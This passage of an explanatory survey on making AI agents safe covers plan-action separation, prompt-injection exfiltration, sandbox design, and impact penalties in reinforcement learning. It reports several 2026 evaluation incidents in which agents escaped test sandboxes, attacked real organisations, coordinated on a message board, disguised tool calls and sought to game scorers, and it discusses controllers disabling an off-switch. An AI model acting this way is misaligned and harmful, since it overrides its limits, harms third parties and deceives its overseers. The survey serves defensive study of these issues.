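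*SPA* (2026) measures part of the loss in completed tasks more cleanly, because it compares the same kind of agent with and without checks on where data came from. Both versions planned first. The checks cut completed tasks from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent, mostly because they rejected plans that fed a tool's untrusted output into a more sensitive tool. They also stopped the four attacks that had succeeded without them, so none of 949 attempts succeeded. Whether a shop should accept this trade-off depends on how much harm one successful attack would do.

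The user may also have to wait longer. Two such systems take extra turns, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) attributes to calls to the quarantined model and, in one of the systems, to additional planning. Some designers openly accept a loss of flexibility. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) quotes researchers whose patterns deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks".

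### An argument that the gap must be closed by design

McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, makes a general case for putting everything an agent does behind one gate. McCann works for the company Mashin and has implemented the idea in a programming language. The argument runs as follows:

1. Any system that acts has two boundaries. One encloses all the effects it can produce, and the other encloses all the effects its rules cover.
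2. Developers usually draw the boundaries separately. Some effects then escape the rules, and some rules govern things the system cannot do.
3. Analysing the agent's programs cannot close the gap in general. Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, shows that no algorithm can decide for every program in a general-purpose language whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Staying within a policy is such a property.
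4. A description of one proposed action is a small piece of data. A program can always decide whether it satisfies a simple rule, such as a refund limit of 50 pounds.
5. If the agent's programs can only produce descriptions, and every description goes through one gate, the two boundaries coincide.

The use of Rice's theorem is correct but easy to overstate. The theorem rules out a checker that gives a perfect verdict on all programs, but still allows a cautious one, such as TACIT's compiler, that rejects some safe programs along with the dangerous ones. A harness can also inspect each tool call as it arrives, because a tool call is a small piece of data. The theorem matters most when the agent can run arbitrary code with direct access to files or the network, such as through a shell.

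McCann also calculates the risk of using a monitor that covers 99 per cent of the ways an agent can act. Over 100 actions, the chance that the monitor misses at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. This assumes that each action has an independent 1 per cent chance of being missed. A real monitor probably misses the same kind of action every time, so the risk depends on how often the agent takes that kind of action.

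Even a gate that checks every effect may let the wrong one through. `Refund(order 1182, £40)` is within the limit whether or not the employee meant order 1182. To catch the mistake, the rule would have to contain the right order number, which a person or program would have to take from the employee's request. McCann concedes that such a system "faithfully executes the bad policy" if it has one. *Intent-Driven Computing* adds that an agent can carry out a harmful plan whose individual steps are all authorized.

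The second paper tests the design on a refund agent. The agent's programs produce "intents", each stating an action, its target, its parameters and the context. The gate allows each intent, denies it or refers it to a person, and records the decision in a ledger that reveals later tampering. In a simulation of 200 refund requests, the agent produced 847 intents. The gate allowed 423, denied 312 and referred 112 to a person. Each decision took about half a millisecond, most of it spent writing to the ledger.

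McCann then ran the recorded intents through a policy with a refund limit of 1,000 dollars instead of 500, and found that 89 of the denied ones would have passed. A shop could use such a replay to test a rule before adopting it. However, the replay covers only what the agent proposed under the old limit, and an agent whose refund went through might have done something different next. The case study also does not report how many allowed refunds were wrong, so it does not show how many mistakes the gate would prevent.

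### Where effects still get through

Bao and Rompf observe that whether something counts as pure depends on what an observer can see. A function that only returns a value still takes time to run, and Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could leak a secret bit by bit if it made a calculation's running time depend on the secret. Agents can also affect the world without an approved action in more ordinary ways.

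Stored memory can expose the planner to untrusted text long after the agent first reads it. For example, the agent might save a note from an order record saying that the customer's refunds go to a different account, and the planner might read that note the next week as part of its own memory. Odersky and colleagues argue that systems such as CaMeL can no longer trace a value's origin once the value enters the model's conversation as ordinary language. TACIT keeps secrets wrapped from one turn to the next, but it relies on the second model not to retain what it has read.

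In McCann's design, the ledger records each intent along with the gate's decision, even when the gate denies the intent. If the agent proposes an email containing a customer's card number, the gate can stop the email, but the number may still be in the ledger, where an auditor could read it. A developer therefore has to decide who may read the records and which values to mask.

McCann describes an agent that retrieves sensitive records from a database, encodes them in a web address, and sends them out by opening that address with a browsing tool. The filter misses this because it checks only outgoing emails. If the browsing tool also went through the gate, a rule would check the request, but it would still have to detect the encoded data or block the address.

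*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) analyses EchoLeak, a related attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. A malicious email makes the assistant include in its reply an image whose address contains the user's data. The plan already includes fetching images, so the attacker does not need to add an action. The paper proposes withdrawing permission to fetch images as soon as the agent has read untrusted text, so images in legitimate emails no longer load.

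A person may act on what the agent reports. TACIT's one failure on AgentDojo was in what the agent told the user. The user had asked it to book a hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the first hotel's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews in full, including the planted recommendation. Odersky and colleagues blame the benchmark's scoring, because their policy allows public reviews to reach the user. That is reasonable for a hotel review. But if the refund agent repeats a planted claim that the shop owes a customer 400 pounds, the employee may pay it by hand, and the payment will not pass through any gate around the agent.

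### Systems that only predict

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose separating reasoning from action completely, with a system that pursues no goals and takes no actions. They propose this because they fear that very capable agents could deceive people or escape human control. Their "Scientist AI" would have one component that generates theories to explain data and another that answers questions with probabilities. For the shop, it could estimate how likely a complaint is to be genuine, but it would have no payment tool and no goal that a payment could serve.

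The system's answers would still affect the world. An election forecast, for example, could influence the result. The researchers suggest having the system make its predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence, so that it has no reason to choose a forecast for its consequences. Another copy of the system could withhold answers that would have unacceptable effects.

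The imagined world removes a motive for manipulation, but people can still react to a forecast. If the system predicts that a product will not sell, the shop may stop stocking it, which guarantees that it will not sell. The forecast may also be less useful in the real world, where people have heard it.

Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI to check another agent's proposed actions. It would estimate the probability that each action would cause harm and block those above a chosen threshold. This check could account for consequences that a simple rule about amounts and recipients would miss. But it would depend on accurate estimates, and people would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Scientist AI is a research plan, so nobody can yet measure how accurate its estimates would be.

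### Learning from what happens

The main objection to these designs is that an agent can't reason well without acting. Programmers find out what their code does by running it. A refund agent may learn that an order has already been refunded only when the payment service rejects the request. A planner that never receives such replies has to foresee every case.

The objection applies much more to systems that fix the plan early than to separation in general. TACIT returns the output of each program before the agent writes the next, so the agent can revise its plan after every step. The compiler's error messages also help, and the researchers think they contributed to the better customer-service scores. CaMeL's planner can write branches, such as stopping if the order is already marked "refunded", but it must write them before the data arrives.

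Tests suggest that planning ahead reduces performance much more for some models than for others. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) compared planners on 20 computer-use tasks. The smaller models did better when they reacted to each step than when they planned without seeing the screen, while GPT-5 wrote longer and more reliable plans and completed more tasks. The sample is too small to rank planners in general.

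The AgentDojo results also differ by model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL completed almost none of the travel tasks, while TACIT completed nearly two thirds. With o4-mini-high, CaMeL did better than TACIT in all four domains, even though its planner had less feedback. The two systems differ in other ways, so feedback may not be the main reason for either result.

Bengio and colleagues argue that science does not need a system that acts, because predictions can be turned into designs for experiments, which people could run before giving the results back to the system. This keeps a person between the reasoning and the action, and it makes sense where each experiment is slow or expensive anyway. It doesn't work for steering a vehicle, where the controller has to respond to new observations many times a second. A controller that learns by trial and error also has to see the consequences of its actions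 during training, so its developer must give it somewhere to make mistakes.

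## Trying actions in simulations and sandboxes first

Before an agent handles a shop's real orders, a developer can test it away from the live system. Tests range from printing a list of the agent's planned actions to running it in a closed environment with the shop's own software. More realistic tests catch more mistakes, but they take more work to build and can do real damage if the developer has left a connection to the live system open.

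### Dry runs

A dry run prints the changes a program would make without making them. If the refund agent produces a list of actions for an interpreter to carry out, the developer only has to swap in an interpreter that prints each one:

```
would refund   order 1182            £40
would email    buyer of order 1182   "We have refunded £40."
```

Someone reading the dry run's output would notice a refund of 400 pounds, a second order or an unexpected recipient. But if a colleague refunded the order a minute ago, the dry run still prints the same two lines, because it doesn't check the order's current state.

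Some dry runs check the current state of what they would change. The file-copying program rsync, for example, can compare two folders and list the files it would copy or delete. A refund tool could likewise read the order and print "already refunded". But a colleague might still refund the order between the check and the payment. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers, Rashidi (2026) compares it to a fault in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Older versions could run a project's code before the user had answered whether to trust that project.

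Dry runs are also awkward for tasks with several steps. The agent needs the reply to each call before it chooses the next, but a dry run doesn't execute the call, so the harness has to either end the run or make up a reply.

### Imitating the tool

ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests agents without requiring anyone to install the tools they call. As Lin and Milani Fard describe it, a language model receives the tool's description and the agent's call, and writes what the tool might have returned. The agent carries on as if the tool had run, and a model then rates the danger of the whole sequence. In the original experiments, agents failed more than 20 per cent of the time.

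For the refund agent, an emulator would return a plausible confirmation, and the developer could see whether the agent then refunds two similar complaints. However, the emulator has no access to the shop's records, so it may confirm a payment that the real service would reject. Lin and Milani Fard give the example of a user who wants to find and stop the five programs using the most processor time. ToolEmu generates fictional programs and identification numbers, so the test can't show which real programs the agent would stop.

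Their own version runs lookups on the real computer only until the agent makes its first simulated change. After that, the model simulates everything, including further lookups, because the real records would not show a simulated payment. For the refund agent, the first lookup would reveal the colleague's refund if the order record included it. A language model decides which actions only read data, so if it mistakes a change for a lookup, the agent could make a real change during the rehearsal.

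There is little evidence for this version. Lin and Milani Fard tested how well a model could judge danger in 162 cases from an existing benchmark. GPT-3.5 judged 54.9 per cent correctly on its own, and 73.5 per cent when GPT-4 first wrote a description of the risks. But the program they used could not yet use results from the real computer. The tests therefore support writing risk descriptions but don't show whether real lookups improve them.

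ToolEmu was designed to avoid the cost and delay of running real software in a sandbox, but these are now less of a problem. Rashidi describes DeltaBox, a sandbox that saves only the differences between one state and the next and can return to an earlier state in a few milliseconds. A tester can let an agent damage real software, then restore it and try again.

A middle option is to write a stand-in for the payment service as an ordinary program with a small database. The program reliably keeps a record of the first refund for when the second request arrives, whereas a model that makes up each reply as it goes may not account for it. But the program enforces only the rules its developer thought of.

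### A copy of the system with test data

The shop can also run its real order system on a separate database and connect it to the payment company's test service, if there is one. The real software then applies its own rules. If the agent sends the 40-pound refund twice, the developer learns whether the test service rejects the second request. The developer can also add awkward cases, such as a lost confirmation or an order with two email addresses.

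Testing on a copy of the real system catches far more than an emulator does, but only where the test data contains the problem. A copy made last night does not include the refund a colleague made a minute ago. Invented orders are usually tidier than real ones, but using real orders puts customers' names and addresses in the test system. If the developer copies the customer table and leaves the mail server connected, emails sent during the test will go to real customers. Payments will also be real if the test system still holds the live payment key.

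### What a sandbox has to close off

A sandbox isolates real software, so the agent can run any command and the tester can see effects that nobody listed. In a sandbox, the hidden usage statistics in the file-writing tool that Adam and colleagues studied would appear as an attempted network connection. The payment company is outside the refund agent's sandbox, so the agent's payments must go to a stand-in or a test service. The sandbox can predict the live payment service's behavior no better than that substitute does.

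Rashidi says to protect files, processes, the network and any credentials the agent can reach. Name lookup, which turns a domain name into a numerical address, needs separate attention because it may still work when the sandbox blocks ordinary connections.

| What to close off | What could go wrong | How to check from outside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The agent reads or changes files on the computer that hosts the sandbox | Put marked files outside the sandbox and compare them after a run |
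| Processes | The agent stops or alters the host's programs, or those of another agent | Start a harmless program outside and have a test script inside try to find and stop it |
| Network | The agent reaches the internet, or an internal service that can reach it | Have a test script contact a server the tester controls, then read that server's log |
| Name lookup | A lookup sends data out as part of the name | Look up an invented name under a domain the tester owns, and see whether the query arrives |
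| Inherited secrets | The harness passes its own keys into the sandbox through settings or shared folders | Search a freshly started sandbox for keys before any agent enters it |

These checks run an ordinary script in place of the agent because neither the prompt nor what the agent reports is evidence that the sandbox is closed. A model can be told that it has no internet access and still be connected. The tester needs to repeat the checks after changing the settings, and to keep the logs where the agent can't write to them.

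A sandbox that passes every check can still be insecure, because the software that enforces its boundary can have faults. Containers are a common, lightweight kind of sandbox, and a fault known as Leaky Vessels let malicious ones reach the host's files until maintainers patched it. Rashidi also cites SandboxEscapeBench, in which capable models were able to exploit known weaknesses deliberately built into containers. Researchers have almost never compared isolation designs on a shared benchmark, so a developer has little evidence for choosing between them.

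### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, several organizations disclosed that agents had acted on real systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had instructed the agents to break into something, often with the usual safeguards switched off, so these incidents are a poor guide to how often an office assistant would do harm. They are much more useful for learning how a supposedly closed test ends up with an open connection.

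Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organizations. The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a practice machine to find hidden text. The prompt said that everything was simulated and that there was no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

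In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

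The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic found them only when it searched for them in late July. The two organizations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. Reading the logs during the tests would probably have revealed the open connection months earlier, and Anthropic lists real-time monitoring among the measures that could have helped.

Other developers had similar trouble. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its models had gone beyond their intended boundaries in tests by two outside partners. With one partner, Irregular, a misconfiguration had connected the test to the internet, the fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and the model attacked a real website, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Meta disclosed that a model under development had hacked a third party's system after a misconfiguration by an independent testing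 company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by the office of US congressman Ted Lieu.

In the largest case, the sandboxes had no direct internet connection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. The agents could install software through an internal package service, which many sandboxes accessed with the same credential. OpenAI explains in its technical report that agents used this service to leave messages for one another and exploited previously unknown faults in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

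The agents ran their own code on 41 of the production machines that Hugging Face uses to serve datasets, obtained live credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents were on the main message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

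OpenAI had several warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity took down the package service. OpenAI rebuilt it, took the shared credential out of new tests and blocked the known faults. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents regained internet access the next day.

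OpenAI says the agents in the attack were looking online for solutions to their tasks, whereas METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read the transcripts. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test that some of them could not pass honestly. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

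The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open so that agents could download tools and the test would show their full abilities. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

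AISI found no real-world harm from the activity, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test itself. General security monitoring caught the activity, and AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert.

Agents took unsanctioned actions in about 8 per cent of AISI's runs, compared with about one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic reviewed. This does not mean that AISI's agents were more reckless, because AISI gave its agents the same hard challenge in every run, with open internet access, while Anthropic searched a large archive of varied tests for cases in which a model had got out of its test environment.

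A faulty task can lead an agent to overstep its limits. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits, though agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed. The shop could cause a milder version of this by rehearsing with a payment tool that always fails, since an agent trying to refund the customer might then try anything else it has access to. It is therefore worth checking that each rehearsal task can be solved within the intended limits, or that stopping and reporting the problem counts as a solution.

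The incidents also show that developers should count any package service, mail server or database that the sandbox shares with anything else as part of the sandbox, because it is a possible way out. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set in the surrounding infrastructure. It is also adding automated probes that regularly test these controls. Two independent layers would have helped with a simple misconfiguration like the one at Irregular, unless the same misunderstanding affected both.

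Transcripts also need protection. METR found that agents had successfully disguised some of their tool calls in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, although only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. A tester could compare the transcript with network records kept outside the sandbox.

### Why a rehearsal may not predict the real run

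An agent that causes no accidents in a closed, well-built sandbox may still cause one on its first day of real work, because the mistake is rare. If the refund agent would pay twice on one order in 100, the chance that 50 rehearsals all go well is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. For 300 rehearsals, it is about 5 per cent. These figures hold only if the runs are independent and the test orders resemble the real ones. If the agent makes the mistake only when a colleague is working on the same order, more rehearsals without a colleague will not reveal it.

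The software around a model also affects how it behaves. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would attack infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions that OpenAI gives customers, rather than the lighter set-up used for research. OpenAI designed and ran this test itself, after the incident, but the difference is large enough to suggest that sandbox results from one harness may not predict how the model will behave when deployed in another.

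An agent may also act differently because it thinks it is in a test. During the Anthropic incident, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then wrongly concluded that the environment was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, and published it.

A test can overstate the danger if the model thinks nothing is real and takes risks it would avoid in ordinary work. It can also understate the danger, because a model that suspects it is being graded may be more careful than usual. A clean result is therefore weak evidence of safety if the model recognized the test. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were acting on the real world, and describes the evidence so far as mixed.

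A model may also continue after recognizing that its actions affect real systems. Opus 4.7 eventually realized in all four of its runs that the company was real, and continued. The internal research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion, but it had already broken in. Anthropic thinks the pattern may mean that newer models respond better, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

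Making a test more realistic reduces the chance that a model will recognize it, but a model accustomed to realistic tests has less reason to stop when it reaches something real. Cybersecurity tests often include lifelike companies and servers, so, as Anthropic points out, Claude could not conclude from a realistic target alone that it had left the exercise. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly specified which systems were in scope. For the refund agent, the developer could name the test orders and the test payment service, and tell the agent to stop if it finds anything else. But adding that "nothing here is real" would give the agent a reason to ignore signs that the developer had connected the wrong payment account.

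## Training a controller to avoid side effects

Trial runs can reveal a learned controller's unwanted behavior, but developers usually have to change the training reward to remove it. Because designers cannot list every kind of damage, an impact penalty subtracts reward for changes to the world in general, including those nobody anticipated.

The best-known designs date from 2018 to 2020, and their inventors tested them in small simulated worlds and in a video game.

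### Reward minus impact

In the version that Krakovna and colleagues use, the controller receives at each step

r(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − β · d(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s*′ₜ₊₁).

The first term is the task's reward for taking action *a*ₜ in state *s*ₜ. The next state is *s*ₜ₊₁, and the designer compares it with a baseline state, *s*′ₜ₊₁. The deviation measure d gives the size of the difference between the two, and the weight β sets how much a given difference reduces the reward.

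A penalty is more flexible than a ban. A ban on making the starting state unreachable would stop a cooking robot from breaking eggs, even if its owner wanted an omelette. With a penalty, the reward for the omelette can exceed the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through a vase are worth less than the penalty for breaking it. The formula doesn't identify the eggs as part of the task, so the designer has to choose a β that makes the penalty smaller than the reward for necessary changes and larger than the gain from unnecessary ones.

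### What to compare the world with

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the controller starts. This works if only the controller changes anything. Krakovna and colleagues show how it can fail otherwise, using a simulated sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer. The controller earns its reward by reaching a goal square, which it can do just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Once the customer has eaten, no action can bring the dish back, so the controller would lose reward for a change the customer made. A controller trained with this baseline therefore learns to knock the dish off the belt, which the researchers call interference.

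The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the controller had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that imagined world too, so the meal incurs no penalty. But this baseline causes a problem when the task is to prevent something. In a second test, the controller earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase breaks in the imagined world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The controller therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to be smashed, a behavior called offsetting.

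At every step, the stepwise inaction baseline compares the result of the controller's latest action with the result of doing nothing instead. The controller receives a penalty only once, when it takes the vase off the belt and earns the reward. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so breaking it would not reduce any penalty.

This baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. If the controller puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the controller did nothing. A one-step comparison would therefore miss the damage. The correction is to compare two futures, one after the action and one after inaction, with the controller doing nothing further in either. This requires a model that can predict how the world will develop.

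### How to measure the difference

One possible deviation measure is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as

R(*x*; *y*) = max over π of E[γᵣᴺ].

Here *N* is the number of steps the controller takes to get from *x* to *y* under policy π, E is the average over chance events, and "max" selects the best policy. The discount γᵣ (0 < γᵣ ≤ 1) makes distant states count as less reachable. If γᵣ is 1, distance does not matter, and in a world without chance R is 1 if the controller can reach *y* and 0 if it cannot.

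Using 1 − R(*s*ₜ; *s*′ₜ) as the penalty has a serious flaw. Any irreversible change brings it to its maximum of 1, so a controller that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking another hundred. Relative reachability corrects this by considering every state the controller might want to reach:

d(*s*ₜ; *s*′ₜ) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(R(*s*′ₜ; *s*) − R(*s*ₜ; *s*), 0).

*S* is the set of all states, |*S*| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state *s*. Each term measures how much harder *s* is to reach from the actual state than from the baseline. The "max" replaces negative differences with zero, so the controller gets no credit for making states easier to reach.

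Suppose a robot can stand in five positions, with a vase that is either intact or broken. That makes ten states, and the robot can reach all of them while the vase is whole. Breaking the vase puts the five intact-vase states out of reach for good. With γᵣ = 1, the deviation is 5/10 = 0.5. If a shortcut through the vase gains 0.2 in reward, the robot's net gain is

0.2 − 0.5β,

which is negative when β is greater than 0.4. Any weight above 0.4 therefore makes the longer route the better choice.

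The threshold depends on the baseline. Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty applies once, when the vase breaks. Under either of the other baselines, it applies at every step while the vase remains broken. Over ten steps the deviations would add up to 5, so a weight above 0.04 would be enough. A designer who changes the baseline therefore has to choose the weight again.

The formula also gives odd results when there are several vases. With two vases, there are 20 states. Breaking the first makes 10 of them unreachable, which gives a deviation of 0.5. Breaking the second makes 5 more unreachable and adds 0.25. Each further broken vase adds half as much as the one before. The measure counts possible states of the world, and that count need not match what people value. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more heavily, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback.

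Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the controller a set of auxiliary reward functions, *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on, which it never has to pursue. For each one, Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total discounted reward of that kind the controller could collect if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued *R*ᵢ as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the formulas are

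Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)|,

Scale(*s*) = Σ Qᵢ(*s*, ∅),

AUP reward(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*).

Both sums run over the auxiliary functions. R is the task's reward, and λ is the weight. Dividing by Scale keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

For the vase, suppose one auxiliary function rewards having an intact vase and another rewards standing at the far end of the room. In this invented example, doing nothing leaves each worth 10, while breaking the vase reduces the first to 0 and leaves the second unchanged. The penalty is 10 and the scale is 20, so the ratio is again 0.5.

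Turner and colleagues generated their auxiliary functions at random. They argue that random goals can discourage damage, even though few of them have anything to do with vases, because damage tends to get in the way of many goals at once. Spilt paint hampers every goal that needs a clean factory floor, and broken equipment hampers every goal that needs the equipment. A controller that keeps its ability to achieve many arbitrary goals will probably also keep its ability to achieve the one its designers failed to write down.

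AUP penalizes increases in a controller's abilities as well as decreases, which matters when someone wants to switch the controller off. A controller that is about to be shut down will soon be unable to achieve anything, so avoiding shutdown increases its abilities compared with doing nothing. A measure that counts only decreases would not penalize the controller for disabling the switch. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing both also discourages the controller from making useful changes.

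### Tests in small grids

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of the three baselines and three deviation measures in tiny grid worlds, including the two with conveyor belts. They trained each controller for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. A score of 1 means the best possible behaviour, and 0 means the unsafe behaviour that each grid was designed to provoke.

In the sushi grid, a controller with no penalty scored 0.8. Adding a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty with the starting-state baseline reduced the score to 0, because the penalty caused the interference it was meant to discourage. With either inaction baseline, the scores were close to 1. In the vase grid, a controller with no penalty scored 0.98, while relative reachability with discounting and the inaction baseline scored 0. Every penalty with the stepwise baseline did well. In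 a third grid, the controller could push a box into a corner and be unable to get it out. Relative reachability and attainable utility prevented this with all three baselines. The simpler unreachability measure failed with all three because it gave the maximum penalty for moving the box in any direction.

For each penalty and grid, the researchers chose the weight β that scored best on a measure of the designer's true preferences. A real designer would not have that measure, so the scores show how well each penalty can work with a good weight, but not whether a designer could find that weight in practice. The controllers also had a perfect model for predicting the effects of inaction.

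Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five grids, changing one part of AUP at a time. Most versions could plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model, but "Model-free AUP" made only one-step comparisons.

| Controller | Keeps a crate out of a corner | Avoids a pacing person | Leaves the off-switch alone | Does not put the vase back | Lets a person receive a pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
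| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, decreases only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model-free AUP | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Model-free AUP's failure with the off-switch shows how much delayed effects matter. Suppose the only auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for each step the controller stays on, and the discount factor is 0.996, as in these tests. Disabling the switch now has a value of 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing now has a value of 249, because the controller could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty therefore reflects a difference of only 1, although staying on and being shut down differ by 250. The model-based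 version simulated doing nothing for several steps, so its penalty reflected the shutdown.

Turner and colleagues credit most of AUP's advantage over relative reachability in the table to their choice of baseline and to counting increases as well as decreases. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same two choices. AUP's clearer advantage is that it can work in larger worlds. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, so a world with a million states has a trillion pairs, while AUP needs to learn one value function for each auxiliary goal. In one of the grids, five random goals were enough.

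### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced a harder test in *SafeLife 1.0*. Their game takes place on a grid that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The controller earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. Nearby green patterns earn nothing, but many are fragile, and a careless move can set off changes that spread across the board. Some levels also have spawners, which keep producing new yellow cells at random.

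To measure side effects, a program runs the game for 1,000 more steps after the controller has finished, and does the same with a copy of the board on which the controller never acted. It then compares the average positions of the green cells on the two boards. The researchers intended this measure only for testing, because a controller trained on it would learn to protect green cells without learning to avoid side effects in general.

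The controllers were trained with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state, then tested on 100 fixed levels of each type. On boards without spawners, the penalty reduced both side effects and task performance. In the building task, a penalty weight of 1 reduced side effects from 0.35 to 0.21 of the possible maximum and task completion from 0.48 to 0.42. A weight of 1.5 reduced side effects to 0.13 and task completion to 0.26.

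The penalty made results worse on boards with spawners. In the removal task, a weight of 0.5 increased the disturbance to yellow cells from 0.09 to 0.91 because, as in the sushi problem, the penalty encouraged controllers to stop new patterns from growing. In a task that only required finding the exit, a weight of 0.1 reduced the success rate from 64 to 6.7 per cent without protecting the green cells at all.

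*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested AUP in SafeLife, whose boards have billions of possible states. The controller first moved at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned from the resulting observations to summarize each view of the board as a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The controller spent the next million steps learning to maximize that number before training on the real task with the penalty. The table compares the results with those of a controller that had no penalty.

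| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP | Simple starting-state penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy boards | Higher | 28% of the ordinary controller's | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
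| Build patterns, with spawners | 111% | 39% | Usually no reward |

These are good results for a method that was given no information about green cells. However, each controller was tested on the boards it had trained on, and side effects tended to increase with the number of different boards. The penalty also did nothing to prevent accidents during training. Turner and colleagues could not fully explain why one auxiliary reward worked better than four or eight, since more had been better in the small grids. They advised developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty.

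### Objections

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) examine each part of the design and find problems that the grid tests were too simple to reveal.

**Doing nothing can be dangerous.** If a controller is driving a car on a motorway, inaction leads to a crash. The stepwise baseline then compares every action with a crash, so almost anything the controller does looks acceptable. Krakovna and colleagues had already noticed that a car on a winding road would receive no penalty for spilling the passengers' coffee, since the coffee would also spill in a crash. Both groups suggest comparing actions with a safe default such as following the road. But designing that default for each task takes expert knowledge, and a general-purpose penalty was supposed to make such work unnecessary.

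**Some offsetting is good.** If a robot opens the front door to go shopping and leaves it open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the robot for the future breakage when it opens the door, and doesn't reduce that penalty if it closes the door behind it. If the measure also counts increases in ability, as AUP does, closing the door adds a further penalty, because it saves a vase that would otherwise have broken.

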